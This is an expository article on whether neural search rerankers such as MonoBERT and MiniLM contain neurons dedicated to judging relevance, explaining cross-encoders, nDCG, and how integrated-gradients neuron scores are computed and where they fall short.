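# Relevance neurons in neural rerankers: how they are identified and whether they are stable

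## Cross-encoders, neurons and what "dedicated to relevance" means

Relevance neurons are individual units in a neural search model that appear to matter more than the rest when the model scores how well a passage answers a query. The term comes from research on rerankers, the models that put a short list of search results into its final order. In any network, some units score higher than others on some measure, and it is still an open question whether relevance neurons exist in a stronger sense than that. It is also an open question whether the same units turn up again when the queries, the document collection, the model or the training run change.

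### One query and three passages

Search systems with a neural reranker work in two steps. A fast first search fetches some hundreds of candidates from the collection, usually with BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. A slower, more accurate model then scores every candidate and sorts the list. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, used the language model BERT for this second step. Their model, now called MonoBERT, is a cross-encoder, which takes the query and the passage as one sequence and outputs a single relevance score. A system that encodes queries and passages separately needs much less computation per query because it can compute the passage vectors in advance, but its model never processes the words of the query and the passage together.

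Take the query "how long do cooked lentils keep in the fridge" and three passages. Passage A gives the answer. Passage B explains how to store dry lentils. Passage C is about how many years a refrigerator lasts. All three share words with the query, and BM25 might well put them in the order B, C, A. Suppose human assessors grade them on a scale from 0 to 3 and give A a 3, B a 1 and C a 0. The usual measure of such a ranking is nDCG@10, which adds up the grades of the first ten results with a discount for each step down the list:

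$$\mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grade of the passage at rank $i$ (some versions use $2^{g_i}-1$ instead). The BM25 order gives 1 + 0 + 3/2 = 2.5. The ideal order, A, B, C, gives 3 + 1/1.585 + 0 = 3.63. nDCG@10 is the actual value divided by the ideal one, here 2.5/3.63 = 0.69. If a cross-encoder scores A at 0.97, B at 0.20 and C at 0.02, the order becomes ideal and nDCG@10 rises to 1.

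Now suppose a researcher switches off some neurons and A's score falls from 0.97 to 0.30. The order is the same, so nDCG@10 is still 1. B overtakes A only when A's score falls below 0.20, and nDCG@10 then drops to 0.80. So removing a neuron that contributes a lot to the score may not change the ranking measure, which matters for experiments that switch neurons off.

A damaged model's score should be compared with the score of a random ordering, which varies by test collection. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, computed what random orderings would score on ten collections. The scores averaged 0.18 and ranged from 0.04 on a set of financial questions to 0.40 on a set about Covid-19 in which many passages are relevant. A damaged model that scores 0.40 on the Covid-19 set therefore ranks no better than chance,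 even though an intact reranker scores only about 0.31 on the financial set.

### From the input to the score

BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a query with $n$ tokens and a passage with $m$, the input to the cross-encoder is

[CLS] $q_1 \dots q_n$ [SEP] $d_1 \dots d_m$ [SEP]

where [SEP] marks a boundary and [CLS] is a special first token that stands for no word at all. Nogueira and Cho cut queries at 64 tokens and the whole sequence at 512. Each token starts out as a vector of $d$ numbers, and every layer of the model updates all of these vectors in two steps.

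The attention step moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and for each token $j$ a head $h$ computes how much to take from every token $i$:

$$\alpha^h_{ji}=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W^h_Q x_j)\cdot(W^h_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha^h_{ji}$ are positive and sum to 1 over $i$. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the head's learned query, key and value matrices ("query" in this sense has nothing to do with the search query), and $d_h$ is the size of the smaller space in which the head works. The head takes the weighted average of the value vectors, an output matrix $W_O$ maps it back to full size, and the layer adds the results of all heads to the vector that was already there:

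$$x'_j=\mathrm{LN}\Big(x_j+\sum_h W^h_O\sum_i \alpha^h_{ji}\,W^h_V x_i\Big)$$

Layer normalisation (LN) rescales a vector to mean zero and unit variance, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. In the lentil example, "lentils" in the query and "lentils" in the passage can affect each other only through attention.

The feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector on its own, without regard to its neighbours:

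$$a_k=\phi\big(w^{\mathrm{in}}_k\cdot x'_j+b_k\big),\qquad x''_j=\mathrm{LN}\Big(x'_j+\sum_k a_k\,w^{\mathrm{out}}_k+b^{\mathrm{out}}\Big)$$

Each hidden unit $k$ compares the incoming vector with a pattern $w^{\mathrm{in}}_k$, passes the result through an activation function $\phi$ (GELU, a smooth curve that is close to zero for clearly negative inputs), and adds a multiple of its output vector $w^{\mathrm{out}}_k$. In both steps, the layer adds to the token's existing vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it.

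After the last layer, everything except the [CLS] vector drops out of the calculation. A small classification head turns that one vector into a probability:

$$P=\sigma\big(w_2\cdot\tanh(W_1x_{[\mathrm{CLS}]}+b_1)+b_2\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the logit $z$, which can be any number, to a number between 0 and 1. What the model has computed about the lentils affects the score only if it reaches the [CLS] position before the logit is computed.

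### Three models

Most of the evidence on neurons in rerankers concerns three cross-encoders, all of which Vast and colleagues compared in 2026. The unit counts in the table follow from the layer sizes.

| | MiniLM-L12 | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 million | 110 million | 340 million |
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 144 | 384 |
| Numbers per token vector | 384 | 768 | 1,024 |
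| Feed-forward hidden units | 18,432 | 36,864 | 98,304 |
| Outputs of all linear maps in the layers | 41,472 | 82,944 | 221,184 |
| Pre-training | distillation of attention | masked words, sentence pairs | masked words, sentence pairs |
| Fine-tuning loss | undocumented | InfoNCE | binary cross-entropy |

Before any training on search, the two BERT models were pre-trained to fill in masked words and to predict, from the [CLS] vector, whether one sentence follows another in a text. MiniLM was pre-trained by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. It learned to reproduce the relations inside the large model's self-attention.

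Fine-tuning then turned each language model into a reranker. For MonoBERT-large the loss was

$$L=-\sum_{\mathrm{relevant}}\log s_j-\sum_{\mathrm{non\text{-}relevant}}\log(1-s_j)$$

so that training pushed the score $s_j$ of each pair separately towards 1 or 0. Vast and colleagues trained MonoBERT-base themselves, with the InfoNCE loss, which sets one relevant passage against seven non-relevant ones for the same query:

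$$L=-\log\frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+}+\sum_{k=1}^{7}e^{z_k}}$$

Adding the same constant to all eight logits does not change this second loss, so MonoBERT-base learned which passage is better, while MonoBERT-large learned whether a passage is relevant on its own. The two tasks could plausibly affect a network's internals differently. The MiniLM reranker's developers did not document its loss, but it may have been listwise, meaning it is computed over a whole ranking at once.

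MonoBERT-base serves as a control because it has the same depth as MiniLM and the same pre-training as MonoBERT-large. It is an imperfect control, since MiniLM and MonoBERT-base differ in vector width as well as pre-training, and the two MonoBERTs differ in both width and depth. The loss also differs between the two MonoBERTs, and possibly between all three models. When two of the models behave differently, the comparison can therefore narrow down the cause but not isolate it.

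### The training domain and everything else

All three models learned relevance from MS MARCO, a collection of about a million queries that real users typed into a search engine, with passages that human annotators marked as relevant. Nogueira and Cho trained on 12.8 million query-passage pairs, less than 2% of the training set, and found that further training brought no improvement. Pre-training evidently supplied much of what a reranker needs, and some of the units that matter for relevance may have formed before fine-tuning.

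MS MARCO is less suited to testing because it has on average one passage per query marked as relevant, and many unmarked passages are relevant too. Researchers who want reliable labels use the TREC Deep Learning tracks (TREC-DL) of 2019 to 2022, which are yearly evaluations on the same kind of data. These in-domain test sets cover 226 queries, with about 417,000 judgments on the four-step scale from the lentil example.

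The studies take their out-of-domain data from BEIR, a benchmark that tests search models on subjects and text types they were not trained for. Vast and colleagues chose the collections closest to ordinary search: FiQA (finance), TREC-Covid, NFCorpus and BioASQ (biomedicine), Natural Questions (general knowledge) and Robust04 (news). "Out of domain" refers only to the fine-tuning. The Natural Questions passages, for example, come from Wikipedia, which BERT saw in pre-training. To avoid this kind of leak, Nogueira and Cho pre-trained BERT from scratch on half of Wikipedia before testing it on another Wikipedia-based collection.

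The rerankers improve on BM25 much more in domain than out of domain. Averaged over the four TREC-DL sets, BM25 scores 0.43 in nDCG@10, and the three cross-encoders score about 0.63 when they rerank its top hundred passages. Over the six other collections, BM25 scores 0.39 and the cross-encoders about 0.45, and on BioASQ all three make the BM25 ranking slightly worse. Because the cross-encoders judge relevance less well out of domain, there is less good performance there to trace to particular neurons.

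The choice of non-relevant passages matters as much as the choice of relevant ones. A hard negative is a non-relevant passage that resembles the query, usually one that a search system retrieved, like the passage on refrigerators. An easy negative is a passage drawn at random, such as one about the Danube. A unit that separates relevant passages from easy negatives may respond only to a topic, or even just a word, that the query and passage share.

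### What counts as a neuron

Two studies of MonoBERT-large define "neuron" differently. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) count every output of every linear map in the model's layers. Each layer has six such maps: query, key, value, attention output, and the two halves of the feed-forward step. The first feed-forward map has 4,096 outputs and the other five maps have 1,024 each, which makes 9,216 neurons per layer and 221,184 in all. Vast and colleagues (2026) count only the 98,304 feed-forward hidden units after the activation function, the $a_k$ above, and treat attention heads separately. One percent of the neurons is about 2,212 under the first definition and 983 under the second.

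A hidden unit takes a separate value at each token position, perhaps a hundred values for one query and passage. Both studies treat the unit as a single neuron for the whole input and add up its contributions over all positions.

The definition is narrower because a single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything. Someone could rotate all the token vectors and adjust the weight matrices around them to compensate. Considering only the linear maps, the model would compute exactly what it did before, but coordinate 517 would hold a mixture of what used to be in hundreds of coordinates. Since many such rotations leave the function unchanged, there is little point in asking what one coordinate does. The same freedom exists inside an attention head. Only the dot product of query and key vectors matters there, so a change of axes in one can cancel a change in the other, and the output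 matrix can cancel a change in the values.

The hidden units of the feed-forward step are different because the activation function $\phi$ acts on each of them separately. Rotating before $\phi$ gives a different result from rotating after it, so the choice of axes affects what the model computes. These units are therefore said to have a privileged basis. The attention weights also have one, because each weight belongs to a particular pair of tokens.

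The argument does not hold exactly for BERT, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean over the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, and a general rotation preserves neither operation. Vast and colleagues also cite later research that found some features in the residual stream that align with single coordinates. Still, more than half of the units in the wide definition (122,880 of 221,184) are of the kind whose axes may be arbitrary. Removing one of them can damage a ranking, but that alone does not show that the unit is a neuron with a function of its own.

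### Four claims in one word

"Dedicated to relevance" can mean at least four things, each of which calls for a different experiment:

1. The unit recurs. It is among the most important units for many queries and many datasets, more often than chance would put it there.
2. The unit is selective. It responds to relevance itself and not to something that often comes with it, such as shared words, and it does not do the same work in tasks that have nothing to do with relevance.
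3. The ranking needs the unit. Switching it off makes the ranking worse, and by more than switching off random units in the same layers.
4. The unit suffices, alone or with a small group of others. The ranking survives when everything outside the group is switched off or frozen.

None of these properties guarantees another. A neuron that helps parse English sentences recurs on every English dataset, and ranking may well depend on it, but it is not selective for relevance. A selective neuron can be dispensable if the model holds the same information elsewhere. Similarly, a group of units can be sufficient for ranking without being necessary, because a second group may do the job equally well.

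The idea of looking for such units came from outside search. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on seven text classification tasks. They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a few artificial tokens at the start of the input. For each feed-forward neuron, they used its mean activation on a prompt token over the training set as a threshold, and treated activation above it as a prediction of one label and activation below it as a prediction of the other. The neuron's score is the accuracy of these predictions, or one minus the accuracy if higher activation indicates the other label. They took the score for the best prompt token in each of five runs and averaged the five scores.

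On movie-review sentiment, the best single neuron did almost as well as the whole prompt-tuned model, scoring 91.6% against 91.8%. The task nearest to passage ranking is QNLI, where the system must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. There the best neuron scored 86.0% and the model 85.7%. On tweets, with three labels, the neurons did much worse than the model, at 56% against 70%. Neurons in a randomly initialised network did little better than guessing on QNLI, at 54.3%, while the pre-trained model with random, untuned prompts had neurons that reached 69.5%. Wang and colleagues concluded that skill neurons most likely arise in pre-training.

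Their study has evidence related to each of the four claims. High-scoring neurons emerged in all five runs, which used different data orders and starting prompts but the same underlying model. To test selectivity, they ranked the neurons for each task and found that the rankings agreed more between tasks of the same type, such as two sentiment tasks, than between tasks of different types. The neurons are therefore selective for a family of tasks, which is a weaker result than selectivity for a single task. Adding random noise to the top neurons lowered accuracy much more than adding it to random neurons, so the model needs the top neurons.

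To test sufficiency, they froze all but the top 2% of feed-forward neurons at their mean values. Prompt tuning on QNLI then reached 81.0% instead of 85.7%. The freezing applied only to the upper nine of twelve layers and left every attention head intact, so the 2% were sufficient alongside the attention heads and the lower three layers. In a reranker, attention is the only component through which query and passage can interact.

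Studies disagree about how closely a neuron's selectivity is tied to its importance. Wang and colleagues found that selective neurons matter more. They cite two earlier studies that agree and one, by Morcos and colleagues in 2018, that reached the opposite conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested only one model, and only on English text classification.

Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, extended the search to large language models. They located neurons for eight tasks with a gradient-based method that focuses on the most significant tokens, then tested them by both inhibition and amplification. Inhibition gives evidence about whether a task needs the neurons. Amplification shows that increasing a neuron's activation changes the output while the rest of the network runs as usual, so it doesn't establish that the neuron is sufficient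 for the task.

In the same year, Vast and colleagues studied the question in rerankers. They scored the units of MonoBERT-large with Neuron Integrated Gradients, which measures each unit's contribution to the output, and found some that ranked high across datasets. They inferred that "there are neurons specifically allocated for relevance" and followed up by switching off the high-scoring units. These experiments address recurrence and need. They also compared the units behind "relevant" verdicts with those behind "non-relevant" ones, which bears on selectivity, but only between the two verdicts. "Specifically allocated" is a stronger claim because it also implies that the units do not do the same work in tasks where relevance plays no part, and the study did not test MonoBERT-large on such a task.

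## Scoring neurons with integrated gradients

Vast and colleagues (2024) identified relevance neurons with a score called Neuron Integrated Gradients (NIG), which extends a method that explains a prediction in terms of its inputs. The input version is easier to understand, and the neuron version can be derived from it in two short steps of calculus.

### From inputs to neurons

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one number inside the model changes. Scoring each input by multiplying its value by its gradient fails under saturation, when the output has levelled off. If a reranker's relevance score for a passage is already near its maximum, a little more evidence hardly changes it. Every gradient is then close to zero, including those of the words that made the score high.

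Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoided the problem by adding up gradients along a path. They choose a baseline input $x'$ that carries no information, such as a black image, and move from it in a straight line to the real input $x$. With $F$ for the model's output and $t$ for the position on the path, the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

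These scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives it from the fundamental theorem of line integrals, which states that integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the difference between the function's values at the end and the start.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, carried the idea over to hidden units. An input affects the output through many units, and the chain rule splits its gradient into one term for each unit in a layer. The conductance of a unit $y$ collects the terms that pass through $y$, from all inputs:

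$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x)=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

This is expensive to compute because it needs the derivative of every unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to limit one of their experiments to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then showed that the inputs can drop out of the formula. Along the path, $x_i-x'_i$ is the speed at which input $i$ changes. Multiplying it by $\partial y/\partial x_i$ and summing over all inputs gives the speed at which $y$ itself changes, so

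$$\mathrm{NIG}^y(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{dt}\,dt$$

At each point on the path, the formula multiplies the unit's rate of change by the output's sensitivity to that unit. A unit scores zero if it changes only where the output is not sensitive to it.

### Two neurons in numbers

Take a network with two inputs and two neurons, $a$ and $b$:

$$a=3x_1+x_2,\qquad b=\max(0,\,2x_2-1),\qquad F=\min(2.5,\;a-b)$$

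Neuron $a$ raises the output, and neuron $b$ lowers it once $x_2$ exceeds 0.5. The output is capped at 2.5 to simulate saturation. The real input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so both inputs equal $t$ along the path. Then $a=4t$, while $b$ stays at zero until $t=0.5$ and equals $2t-1$ after that. The difference $a-b$ reaches 2.5 at $t=0.75$, and the output stays flat from there on.

Up to $t=0.75$ the output rises by 1 for every unit of $a$, and $a$ moves at speed 4, so its score is 4 × 0.75 = 3. Neuron $b$ moves at speed 2 between $t=0.5$ and $t=0.75$, and the output falls by 1 for every unit of $b$, so its score is −2 × 0.25 = −0.5. Together they make 2.5, which is exactly the change in the output. Conductance also shows which input each part came from:

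| | Through $a$ | Through $b$ | Total for the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Total for the neuron | 3.00 | −0.50 | 2.50 |

Gradient times activation at the real input would give both neurons a score of zero, because the output is flat there.

A real network has no such tidy integral, so a program replaces it with a sum over $N$ points $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$ on the path:

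$$\mathrm{NIG}^y(x)\approx\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(x^{(n)})}{\partial y}\Big(y(x^{(n)})-y(x^{(n-1)})\Big)$$

With ten steps, the toy network gives 2.8 and −0.4, which add up to 2.4 instead of 2.5. With a hundred steps, the total is within 0.02 of the right value. Vast and colleagues used 100 steps for MonoBERT-large and checked that the remaining error was small. This is a normal choice. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) puts the usual range at 20 to 1,000, and 128 steps were enough for the image classifier in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021). The method is attractive because a hundred forward and backward passes score all 221,184 units for one query and passage, whereas switching off each unit in turn would take 221,184 forward passes.

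### Adding up within a layer

The scores of $a$ and $b$ add up to $F(x)-F(x')$ because the two neurons form a complete layer, so the inputs can affect the output only through them. Lundström, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, write such a network as $F(x)=G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the layer and $G$ does everything after it. By the chain rule, the output's speed is the sum of sensitivity times speed over the units in the layer. Integrating that sum gives $F(x)-F(x')$.

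If the difference $s=a-b$ is a unit in the next layer, the whole change passes through it, so its score is 2.5. Adding the scores of $a$, $b$ and $s$ gives 3 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 5, twice the actual change, because the sum counts the same effect once at $a$ and $b$ and again at $s$.

In BERT, the integrated gradients scores of the hidden units in one feed-forward layer sum to the part of the change in the model's output that passes through those units. This may not equal the whole change, because part of the effect bypasses the units through the residual stream.

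Vast and colleagues ranked units pooled from 144 linear maps in 24 layers. Sorting the units in one list makes sense because all their scores measure change in the same output. But the scores have no fixed total, so one can't infer from the list that the top 1% of units carry, say, 30% of the relevance judgment.

### Adapting the score to ranking

NIG gives a separate score for each unit at each token position on each input. Vast and colleagues wanted one score per unit for the whole task, so they summed each unit's scores over all positions and then averaged the sums over many query-passage pairs. Averaging addresses Wang and colleagues' objection that the results of gradient methods depend on the input. Vast and colleagues included only pairs for which MonoBERT's prediction matched the human label. The pairs came from the 2019 TREC test set for MS MARCO and seven collections from other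 fields.

The baseline is harder to choose for text than for images. The path runs through the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, and most points on it correspond to no actual text. At its start the model should favour neither verdict. Vast and colleagues tried several replacements on 1,000 MS MARCO inputs and measured the average difference between the probabilities of the two labels, "relevant" and "non-relevant":

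| Input | Remaining difference between the labels |
|---|---|
| Original text | 1 |
| All tokens replaced by padding | 0.21 |
| All tokens replaced by zero vectors | 0.67 |
| Only the query replaced, by padding or by zeros | 1 |

Padding tokens are filler used to bring short texts up to a common length. Leaving out only the query would make a useless baseline, because the model stays as confident as before even though the passage has nothing left to be relevant to. Vast and colleagues therefore chose full padding, which is the closest to neutral but not fully neutral. On a single input, a difference of 0.21 between the two labels means a split of about 0.6 to 0.4. By completeness, the attributions over a complete layer then sum to only 0.4 for the label that starts at 0.6, and to 0.6 for the other label.

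They also repeated the whole experiment with zero vectors as the baseline, an approach adapted from earlier research on models that encode two texts separately. The conclusions held, but removing the top neurons changed the rankings less, and more of those neurons were in the middle layers.

From the mean scores the researchers built three kinds of sets. The top-t% set of a dataset $c$, here $\mathrm{Top}_t(c)$, contains the $t$ percent of units with the highest mean score on it. They used thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent in 2024, and 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent in 2026. For a pool $C$ of datasets, the intersection set and the fusion set are

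$$\mathrm{Inter}_t(C)=\bigcap_{c\in C}\mathrm{Top}_t(c),\qquad \mathrm{Fus}_t(C)=\mathrm{Top}_t\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathrm{NIG}_c\Big)$$

The fusion set always contains $t$ percent of the units, while the intersection set may be empty. Suppose one unit scores 0.09 on one dataset and zero on two others, and a second unit scores 0.02 on all three. Their means are 0.03 and 0.02, so fusion ranks the first unit higher even though it matters on only one dataset. If a score of 0.015 is enough to enter each dataset's top set, only the second unit is in the intersection. Fusion can also average the scores for the two labels on one dataset.

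### Where the top neurons of MonoBERT-large lay

Vast and colleagues located the top 1% of units behind "non-relevant" verdicts on MS MARCO, the set whose removal did the most damage. The largest concentration was in the last two of the model's 24 layers, where they suspect the model gathers its signals into the [CLS] token. A smaller concentration stretched over layers 7 to 12. Most of the top units in these middle layers were outputs of the value map and the attention output map, and none came from the query or key maps. Feed-forward units also gained in importance there.

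That last finding is odd, since a head's queries and keys determine which tokens it connects. Vast and colleagues suggest that the queries and keys do the matching and the value map then filters the information that passes through, which would make the signals in the queries and keys redundant.

For the keys, part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Adding the same vector to the keys of all tokens shifts every attention score of a given token by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. The gradients of a key unit therefore always sum to zero over all positions. Any part of the unit's activation that is the same at every position adds nothing to its summed score, which reflects only differences between positions. Value units don't have this limitation, so counting top units by type understates the role of the keys.

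### "Relevant" and "non-relevant" neurons

In their 2024 study, Vast and colleagues scored neurons by their contribution to the "relevant" output on relevant passages and to the "non-relevant" output on non-relevant ones, then took the top-scoring set for each label. The two sets were almost entirely different on every dataset that had both labels. They concluded that two independent sets of neurons handle relevance, and pointed to similar findings in sentiment analysis.

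Some of this separation follows from how the scores were computed. MonoBERT-large has two outputs, which a softmax turns into probabilities that sum to 1, so whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. On any single input, a unit's score for "non-relevant" is therefore its score for "relevant" with the sign reversed. When the units are sorted by signed score, the top of one list is the bottom of the other, so the two top sets cannot overlap, whatever the network does.

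A neuron's scores for the two classes are exact opposites if $F$ is a probability, but only approximately so if $F$ is a logit, the value before the softmax. The training loss pushes the two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts at every step, so they should end up nearly opposite. Shrikumar and colleagues corrected for the same problem in an image classifier with ten classes. A unit that contributes equally to all classes doesn't change the softmax output, so they subtracted the mean contribution across classes from the contribution to each class. With two classes, this correction makes the logit scores exact opposites.

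But the study used different passages for the two labels, which leaves room for overlap. Consider two units and their average push towards "relevant":

| | On relevant passages | On non-relevant passages | Score for "relevant" | Score for "non-relevant" | Mean of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit $k$ | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.005 |
| Unit $m$ | +0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.035 |

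Unit $k$ pushes the prediction towards "relevant" for every passage. It therefore ranks high on the list for relevant passages and low on the other, which makes it look specific to relevant passages even though its effect is the same for both kinds. Unit $m$ pushes towards "relevant" for relevant passages and towards "non-relevant" for the others, so it would appear in both top sets. The near-empty overlap therefore suggests that few of the highest-scoring units behave like $m$, but it does not show that the model uses separate groups of neurons for relevant and non-relevant passages.

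Earlier work on sentiment analysis fits this reading. Dhamdhere and colleagues plotted the sign of the conductance of 256 filters, the hidden units of a convolutional network, over about 4,000 sentences. Almost every filter contributed to only one sentiment, positive or negative. Units with a fixed direction will produce separate top-scoring sets for the two labels. The units in these sets do differ in function, but the difference is in the direction each pushes the output, and the same unit can be active on both positive and negative text.

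Two random sets, each containing 1% of the units, would share about 1% of their members, or 22 out of 2,212. An overlap near zero is therefore close to what unrelated rankings would give. Comparing the top set for one label with the bottom set for the other would be more informative, as would ranking units by the absolute value of their scores. If the top units for one label were the bottom units for the other, the two top sets would be opposite ends of a single scale. Vast and colleagues reported neither comparison.

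The last column of the table gives the score that decides membership in the fusion set. If one output always rises by as much as the other falls, the mean of a unit's two scores is half the difference between its effect on relevant passages and its effect on non-relevant ones, so any effect common to both cancels out. Unit $m$ then ranks far above unit $k$, which is the right order when the goal is to find neurons that distinguish relevant passages from non-relevant ones.

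### Scoring two passages against each other

In their 2026 study, Vast and colleagues built this contrast into the score itself. They gave the model the same query with a relevant passage, $x_+$, and with a non-relevant one, $x_-$, and scored each unit's contribution to the gap between the two logits:

$$\mathrm{NIG}^y(x_+,x_-)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,\sigma\Big(z\big(x'_++t(x_+-x'_+)\big)-z\big(x'_-+t(x_--x'_-)\big)\Big)}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{dt}\,dt$$

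The sigmoid of the gap can be read as the probability that the model prefers the relevant passage. Its negative logarithm is the InfoNCE loss with a single non-relevant passage. Since the unit takes one value with each passage, the chain rule gives two terms. Writing $\Delta$ for the gap between the logits,

$$\mathrm{NIG}^y(x_+,x_-)=\int_0^1\sigma'(\Delta)\left(\frac{\partial z_+}{\partial y_+}\frac{dy_+}{dt}-\frac{\partial z_-}{\partial y_-}\frac{dy_-}{dt}\right)dt$$

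A unit that raises both logits equally along the path now scores zero, which helps with selectivity. The path from padding to a real text covers everything that distinguishes language from filler, including the parsing of ordinary sentences, and the 2024 score counted a unit's contribution to all of it. The pairwise score removes what the two passages have in common. It also produces one set of top units per dataset instead of two, so there are no longer separate sets for the two labels to explain.

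The pairwise form also makes the baseline closer to neutral. At the start of the path both inputs are padding, so their logits should be about equal even if the model is biased towards one label, and the sigmoid of their difference should be close to $\sigma(0)=0.5$. In the lentil example, passage A scored 0.97 and passage B 0.20, so their logits are 3.48 and −1.39. The sigmoid of the gap, 4.86, is 0.992, so the change to explain is $0.992-0.5\approx0.49$.

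The placement of the steps matters because the slope of the sigmoid falls from 0.25 where the logits are equal to 0.008 where they differ by 4.86. Points on the path where the preference is already clear add almost nothing to the integral. In the toy network, every step beyond $t=0.75$ is also wasted. Vast and colleagues therefore used Integrated Decision Gradients, an algorithm that puts most of the steps where the model's decision changes. This makes the sum more accurate for the same number of steps, but the score still depends mainly on one stretch of the path. If the preference forms early, the inputs on that stretch are mostly padding.

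The scores cover only the components with a privileged basis, which are the feed-forward neurons and the attention heads. A head's score is the sum over its attention weights.

The 2024 study found that the top units of MonoBERT-large clustered in the last two layers. With the new scores, the 2026 study found that no layer stood out in any of the three rerankers, importance tended to fall with depth, and heads were more prominent than feed-forward neurons relative to their number. The two studies differ in which units they count, how they treat the labels, where they place the steps and which data they use, so it is unclear which difference moved the peak. But a peak that depends on such choices is weak evidence about where a model computes relevance.

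### What a high score leaves open

A NIG score measures how much of the change in the output passed through a unit, not what the unit responds to. Vast and colleagues encountered this limitation in both MonoBERT models, where many of the highest-scoring attention transfers led to [SEP] tokens, which mark boundaries in the input. If these transfers carried information about relevance, feed-forward neurons at the same positions should also have been important, but they were not. The researchers concluded that the attention heads probably direct surplus attention to [SEP], and that NIG does not always find the neurons that matter for modelling relevance.

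Negative scores are also hard to interpret. In the pairwise version, a negative score means that the unit's changes along the path narrowed the gap between the relevant and the non-relevant passage. The unit might respond to a misleading cue, keep another unit's output from growing too large, or even be useful on passages outside the sample. Vast and colleagues did not examine or explain such units. They also warn that a score near zero does not justify removing a unit.

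The toy network shows that a neuron's score does not measure how necessary the neuron is to the output. Neuron $b$ has a score of −0.5, but setting it to zero, its baseline value, leaves the output at 2.5 because $a$ alone exceeds the ceiling. Setting only $a$ to zero lowers the output from 2.5 to −1, a drop of 3.5, although its score is 3. The change in output matches the sum of the scores only when both neurons are set to their baseline values.

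The size of this mismatch in practice depends on the network. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with the effect of switching off single filters, and found an average correlation of 0.79 in an image classifier and 0.88 in their sentiment network. Conductance therefore predicts the effect of single removals fairly well in both networks. In the image classifier, removing an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters changed the prediction. The sentiment network was more redundant, with many influential filters for every input.

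The effect of removing a group of neurons is harder to predict from their scores. Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of the neurons in one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits to their baseline values, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 256 for NIG, 255 for the product of the gradient and the change in activation, and 146 for DeepLIFT, an older method that propagates differences from the baseline through the network by fixed rules. They note that DeepLIFT is also faster, but may not always be the better choice because, unlike NIG, it can give slightly different scores to two networks that compute the same function. They advise against using the product in most cases because it is prone to saturation. None of these networks was a transformer.

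### Do different methods pick the same neurons?

If several methods with different assumptions select the same neurons, the selection is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods for finding neurons in BERT and two related models that respond to a linguistic concept, such as a part of speech. Two of the methods compare activations on words with and without the concept, and the other four train a classifier on the activations and rank the neurons by how much the classifier relies on them.

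For the top 10 to 50 neurons in a layer of BERT, the pairs of methods that agreed most overlapped by up to 66%, compared with less than 3% for a random selection. One of these pairs was a simple difference of mean activations and a classifier, so their agreement wasn't due to a shared technique. Other pairs overlapped by less than 30%, including the two methods that work directly on activations, and one method agreed with hardly any of the others. The method that agreed most with the others on average had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.27 with them. Agreement for two of the classifier-based methods was also clearly lower in the last layer than in the middle of the network, and the last layers are where the 2024 study of MonoBERT-large found its main peak.

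These results apply to NIG only indirectly, because none of the six methods uses gradients and they rank neurons by their link to a concept in the text, whereas NIG ranks them by their effect on an output. Fan and colleagues also defined neurons as the 768 numbers in a token's vector, and the axes those numbers are measured along may be arbitrary.

For rerankers, the closest comparison concerns attention heads. Vast and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest NIG scores in each model and checked them against an information bottleneck, a method that learns which attention transfers can be replaced with noise without harming the predictions. The bottleneck kept transfers between query and passage in nine of the ten heads for MiniLM, eight for MonoBERT-base and nine for MonoBERT-large. How strongly this supports the NIG scores depends on what share of all heads keep such transfers.

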